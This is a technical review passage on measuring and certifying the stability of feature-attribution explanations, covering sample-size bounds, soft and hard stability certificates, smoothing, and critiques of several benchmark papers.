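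Rotating or shifting the images reduced stability more than changing their brightness did. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the attribution maps from before and after each change pixel by pixel, and note that geometric changes break the maps' alignment. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right, a correct map should move with it, but that map then gets a lower stability score. Moving the second map back before the comparison would remove most of this effect.

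The filter is sensible, but the published retention rates (the shares of perturbed images that keep their predicted class) are inconsistent. Retention averages 13% across the five kinds of perturbation but 35% across the three datasets, although both averages should cover the same combinations. The highest rate for shifted images in any setting is 0.6%, or at most 240 of the 40,000 ImageNet images, yet the paper reports that the smallest retained group has 553 pairs. It is also hard to see why a small shift would preserve only 0.1% of predictions on average when a 15-degree rotation preserves 31%. The claim that up to 99% of pairs involve a changed prediction is therefore doubtful.

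Filtering can also bias a comparison of architectures, because it leaves a different set of images for each network. A fragile network is left with only the easiest images, and its explanations may look stable for that reason. Using only the images that remain for every network would avoid this, much as Elangovan and Ting did with their X-rays. The predicted class can also stay the same while confidence falls sharply, for example from 95% to 40%. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a limit on the change in confidence as a stricter alternative but did not use one.

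### What a fair test needs

A researcher who calculates correlations after an experiment, with 15 dataset properties, several explanation methods and several measures of stability, will probably find some strong ones by chance. To test a forecast fairly, she has to fix the formula, the explanation method and the measure before she sees any stability scores. If the forecast is made before training, the formula also can't use the trained weights.

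She then has to apply the formula to datasets that were not used to design it. Related datasets must stay on the same side of this split. For example, if the formula comes from one version of a loan log, another version with the same cases but different outcomes does not count as a new dataset.

The forecast should also beat a simple baseline, such as the method's average stability on earlier datasets or a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the column count. If the forecast and the baseline were equally good, the forecast would have the smaller error on about 15 of 30 new, independent datasets. It would need the smaller error on at least 21 of them for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

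The stability scores need controls. Reruns on unchanged inputs would measure the noise floor, and training each architecture with several seeds would show whether differences between architectures exceed the variation between training runs. The freight study found that this variation can be large for neural networks, so someone comparing one network per architecture could easily mistake it for an effect of architecture.

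None of the benchmarks above meets these conditions. Khan and colleagues came closer when they tested astuteness, because their theorems fixed the formula before they measured the explanations. However, the formula required a trained model and ranked datasets unreliably, and they did not compare it with a simple baseline. Covert and Lee checked their forecasts of sampling noise against longer runs, but those forecasts required a pilot run as well as a trained model. No published study appears to have fixed a forecast before training and then tested it on unseen datasets against a baseline such as feature count.

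## Measuring and certifying stability on the trained model before release

After training a model, a developer can perturb some inputs, recompute the explanations and count how often they change. A forecast is useful only if it takes less compute than this measurement, comes earlier, or covers cases that the measurement misses.

### How many samples an estimate needs

The developer can estimate the share τ of small input errors that leave an applicant's top reason unchanged. She draws N errors at random, records 1 for each error that leaves the top reason unchanged and 0 for each that changes it, and takes the average, τ̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far τ̂ is likely to be from τ, whatever the model.

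The proof starts from Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity exceeds c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Apply this to exp(sN(τ̂ − τ)) for some s > 0. Each record X lies between 0 and 1, and for any such variable with mean τ, the mean of exp(s(X − τ)) is at most exp(s²/8). The records are independent, so these factors multiply:

P(τ̂ − τ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(Ns²/8 − sNε).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2Nε²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so the total probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

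N = log(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where log is the natural logarithm. For an error of 0.1 with 90% confidence, N is 2.996/0.02, or 150. An error of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many samples, about 15,000. Higher confidence is much cheaper: 95% confidence in an error of 0.1 takes 185.

N does not depend on the number of features or the size of the network, and it is large enough even for the worst case, τ = 0.5. If the true share is 0.95, about nine in ten runs of 150 samples will give an estimate within 0.03 of it.

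This guarantee applies to a single applicant. If the developer tests 2,000 applicants separately, up to 200 of the estimates can be expected to be off by more than 0.1. To be 90% confident that all 2,000 estimates are within 0.1, she divides δ by 2,000, which raises N to 530 per applicant. If she needs only the average over applicants, 150 independently drawn applicants with one error each are enough.

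The records can be any scores between 0 and 1, so the formula also works for average top-three overlap. For astuteness, each record is a pair of nearby inputs.

### Hard and soft stability

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to explanations that select a set of features. They keep the highest-scoring features, blank out the rest and record the model's prediction. They then test whether the prediction stays the same when they restore some of the blanked features.

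An explanation is hard stable at radius r if adding any set of up to r features leaves the predicted class unchanged. Soft stability instead measures the stability rate τᵣ, the probability that the class stays the same when the added set is drawn uniformly from all sets of up to r features. Hard stability means that τᵣ = 1.

The certification algorithm estimates τᵣ by drawing N sets, running the model on each and counting the unchanged predictions. To draw uniformly, it first picks a set size k with probability proportional to the number of sets of that size, then picks k of the blanked features at random. Jin and colleagues used ε = δ = 0.1, which requires 150 draws.

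If no draw changes the prediction, the developer can make a stronger statement. If more than a share ε of the sets changed the prediction, the chance that N draws would all leave it unchanged would be at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = δ = 0.1, 22 draws are enough to make this chance at most δ. With 150 unchanged predictions, the developer can be 90% confident that at most 1.5% of the sets change the prediction. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but their own definition of hard stability is stricter because it allows no exceptions.

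Each photograph has 196 patches, of which the explanation selects 49. The other 147 can form 10,879 sets of up to two patches. If exactly one of these sets changes the prediction, 150 draws have a 1.4% chance of finding it. At radius 1, which allows sets of up to one patch, there are 148 sets, so checking them all takes fewer model runs than 150 draws and gives an exact answer.

Large radii are also misleading, because most subsets of 147 patches contain about half of them. At radius 100, a typical draw adds about 74 patches and almost none adds more than 90, so the stability rate hardly changes beyond radius 90. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that fixes the exact number of added features, which would avoid this problem.

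### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers the predicted class, not the attribution scores. In the loan model, the gradient ranks debt first at (1, 1.1) and income first at (1, 0.9). If each explanation keeps only the top feature and the other is set to zero, the model's scores are 3.3 and 2.0. Restoring the other feature gives 2.3 and 2.0. All four scores are refusals, so both explanations are hard stable, even though the applicant's main reason changed when she corrected her debt.

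The definition also compares each prediction with the model's prediction from the selected features alone, not with the original prediction. If the model predicts a coral reef from the selected patches of a turtle photograph, and still does as other patches are added back, the stability rate is 1. The developer therefore has to check separately that the selected features reproduce the original prediction.

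### Guarantees from random masking

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), Xue, Alur and Wong obtained guarantees that hold for every set of added features, but only by changing the model. Their smoothed model averages the original model's outputs over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. An added feature matters only in the masks that keep it, so it changes each class probability by at most λ. Adding r features can therefore narrow the gap between the top two classes by at most 2λr, so the prediction cannot change while 2λr is smaller than the gap.

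Because the gap is at most 1, the guaranteed radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ), which is 1 for λ = 0.5, 2 for λ = 0.25 and 4 for λ = 0.125. Larger radii require heavier masking, which lowers accuracy.

On their research site, DebugML, Jin and colleagues describe their guarantees as "orders of magnitude greater than existing methods". Their radii are much larger, but their sampling certificate permits some added sets to change the prediction, whereas Xue and colleagues' guarantee has no exceptions within its radius.

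Sampling doesn't require smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate while largely preserving accuracy. To explain why, they write the model's score as a sum of weights for groups of features, where a group's weight counts only when all its features are present. Smoothing masks features at random, keeping all k features of a group with probability λᵏ, so it multiplies the group's weight by λᵏ. At λ = 0.5, the weight of a three-feature group falls to an eighth of its original value.

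The resulting lower bound on the stability rate is 1 − Q/γ for the original model and 1 − λQ/γ for the smoothed one. Q is the sum of the absolute weights of the groups that new features can complete, each multiplied by the probability that they complete it. γ is the distance from the score to the decision boundary.

The proof leaves out groups that contain both selected and added features. Suppose the score is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, and the explanation selects one of them. Q is then zero, so the bound gives a stability rate of 1, but adding the other feature moves the score from 0 to 1. Including the mixed groups in Q corrects the bound, and smoothing still shrinks every term by at least the factor λ.

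A second problem is that the bound uses the same γ for both models, even though smoothing can also move the score closer to the boundary. If the score is a plain sum of feature effects and the boundary is at zero, masking multiplies every score by λ and changes no prediction. The bound then improves, but the stability rate does not. The evidence that mild smoothing helps is therefore mainly experimental.

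### Experiments on photographs and tweets

The image tests used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a vision transformer and two ResNets. The language tests used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 10,653 items from six tweet-classification tasks, such as detecting irony or hate speech. Each token counted as one feature. Jin and colleagues selected the top quarter of features according to LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and MFABA (another gradient-based method). They also selected features at random for comparison.

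On the photographs, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method did better than random selection. On the tweets, the methods were harder to tell apart, so the ranking from one kind of data was of little use for the other. In one photograph, LIME's explanation was hard stable only up to radius 2, because adding three particular patches changed the prediction from loggerhead sea turtle to coral reef.

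Jin and colleagues tested mild smoothing on 200 photographs and 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens. The stability rate rose most for the two ResNets, and more for RoBERTa than for the vision transformer. They selected features at random, so the test measured how the models respond to added features but not how much smoothing helps LIME or SHAP. Accuracy fell more gradually for the transformers, probably because their training already involves random masking.

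Smoothing also slows certification. With 32 masks per smoothed output, 150 draws take 4,800 model runs for each input and radius. Jin and colleagues add that the results depend on how the program masks features and how many it selects, and that random sampling may not be enough where someone could deliberately choose the worst set of features to add.

### Dividing by the change in the model

The relative stability scores that Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2022 do measure changes in the attribution. Each score is the largest value, over small perturbations that keep the predicted class, of

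‖(e − e′)/e‖ / change,

where e and e′ are the attributions before and after, and the division by e is feature by feature. The change in the denominator is the relative change in the input, the relative change in the values of a hidden layer, or the absolute change in the model's raw output.

When the loan applicant corrects her debt, the gradient goes from (−1, 3) to (2, 0). The relative changes in its two components are 3 and 1, so the vector of relative changes has length 3.16.

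| Denominator | Its change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.18 | 17.4 |
| Hidden unit, max(0, x₂ − x₁) | 1 | 3.2 |
| Output | 0.3 | 10.5 |

The hidden unit switches off at the same moment, so the explanation looks fairly stable relative to the model's internal representation. That is a fair way to judge the explanation method, but the input ratio matters more to the applicant, because she made a small correction and received a different reason.

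The formula fails if she makes the same change in reverse, because debt has an attribution of zero at (1, 0.9), which makes its relative change infinite. More generally, features that hardly matter can dominate the score because the formula divides by their tiny attributions.

Agarwal and colleagues also use Lipschitz constants to relate the scores. If a hidden layer changes by at most L₁ times the change in the input, the input ratio is at most L₁ times the representation ratio, apart from a scaling factor. On Adult Income, the resulting bounds were on average 233% higher than the measured values. The bounds can't replace measurement, because computing the representation ratio already requires both explanations.

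The tests covered Adult Income, German Credit and COMPAS, a set of records on defendants released on bail. They used 100 inputs from each dataset and 50 perturbations of each input. SmoothGrad was the most stable of the seven methods relative to representation and output, by an average of 12.7%. Hoeffding's inequality does not bound the error in an estimated maximum, and untested perturbations may give a larger ratio. But 50 independent draws give 90% confidence that at most 4.5% of perturbations have a ratio above the largest one observed.

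### The Explanation Reliability Index

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures the drift Δ, the average rather than maximum distance between the explanations before and after a change, and converts it to an index, 1/(1 + Δ). A drift of 0 gives an index of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. The index has separate versions for input noise, duplicated features, model updates, shifts in the data and successive steps of a time series.

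If the attribution has Lipschitz constant L and the noise has average length ε, the drift is at most Lε and the index is at least 1/(1 + Lε). Sengupta and colleagues also consider how tight such bounds are. This general bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because some models reach it. For the model f(x) = L‖x‖²/2, the gradient is Lx, so any step δ changes the attribution by exactly L‖δ‖ and the drift equals Lε.

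Further assumptions can greatly tighten the bound on drift. With 100 features, independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has an average length of about 10σ, so the general bound on the average drift is about 10σL. If the attribution responds to only one direction of the input, at rate L, the average drift is about 0.8σL. The general bound is larger because it allows for noise that always points in the worst direction, which random errors rarely do.

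The main theorem's version of the bound applies much more narrowly, because it assumes that the explanation depends on the input only through the model's output. The theorem therefore doesn't cover gradients or Shapley values, which can differ between inputs with the same output. In the loan model, the inputs (1, 1.1) and (1.15, 0) both score 2.3, but their gradients are (−1, 3) and (2, 0), and their Shapley values are (0.5, 1.8) and (2.3, 0).

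Sengupta and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to set their sample sizes, but they list 150 samples for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, although their formula gives 185. All four sizes they list match the formula with log(1/δ) in place of log(2/δ), which limits the error in only one direction. The inequality also requires distances between 0 and 1, but the average drift of random explanations in their benchmark reached 32.6.

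Other benchmark figures are doubtful. For example, SHAP has a drift of −0.29 across model updates on one dataset, but an average distance cannot be negative. In a separate test, a higher index did not mean a more informative explanation. Multiplying each gradient by its input gave an index of only 0.21 over time, yet a linear model built on the top-ranked features explained 87% of the variation in the target. A constant explanation had a perfect index but explained none of that variation.

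### Measurement compared with a forecast

The computation needed to measure stability depends on whether the program has to recompute the explanation. Jin and colleagues' certificate takes 150 model runs per input and radius. A single KernelSHAP explanation in Patel's census study took 60,000 model outputs, or about 2.5 seconds. At that speed, explaining 150 perturbed copies takes about six minutes for one applicant and more than four days for 1,000 applicants. Estimating only the average over applicants takes 300 explanations, or about 13 minutes. The developer should also rerun some explanations on unchanged inputs, since part of any measured change may be sampling noise.

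Once the model exists, a 13-minute test is more useful than most forecasts of input robustness. Khan and colleagues' astuteness forecasts were sometimes far below the measured areas. Each pair of inputs contributes a value between 0 and 1 to such an area, so 150 independent pairs would have been enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 90% confidence.

A forecast has a greater advantage before training. A developer would have to train 125 networks to compare the 25 combinations of activation and weight decay that Dombrowski and colleagues tested, with five seeds each. The theory can narrow the choice beforehand, because it mostly predicted the direction of each effect correctly. Measuring retraining stability takes even more training runs. The flip rate is a share of model pairs, so 150 independent pairs would require 300 runs.

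Measurement alone doesn't identify the cause of a poor result. If the top reason stays the same under only 60% of small errors, the remedy could be a smoother activation, a larger SHAP background or an explanation without LIME's bins. The theory is a guide to which of these to try, and a second measurement can check whether the change worked.

Neither approach is reliable if the deployment data differ from the test data. Suppose explanations are stable for 95% of test cases, but 10% of next year's applicants belong to a group absent from the test. If none of that group's explanations are stable, the overall rate falls to 85.5%, and testing more applicants from the old population would not have revealed this. Astuteness forecasts have the same weakness because they also use the old distribution. A Lipschitz limit that training enforces for every possible input still holds after the shift,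 provided the model, the explanation method and its reference stay fixed.
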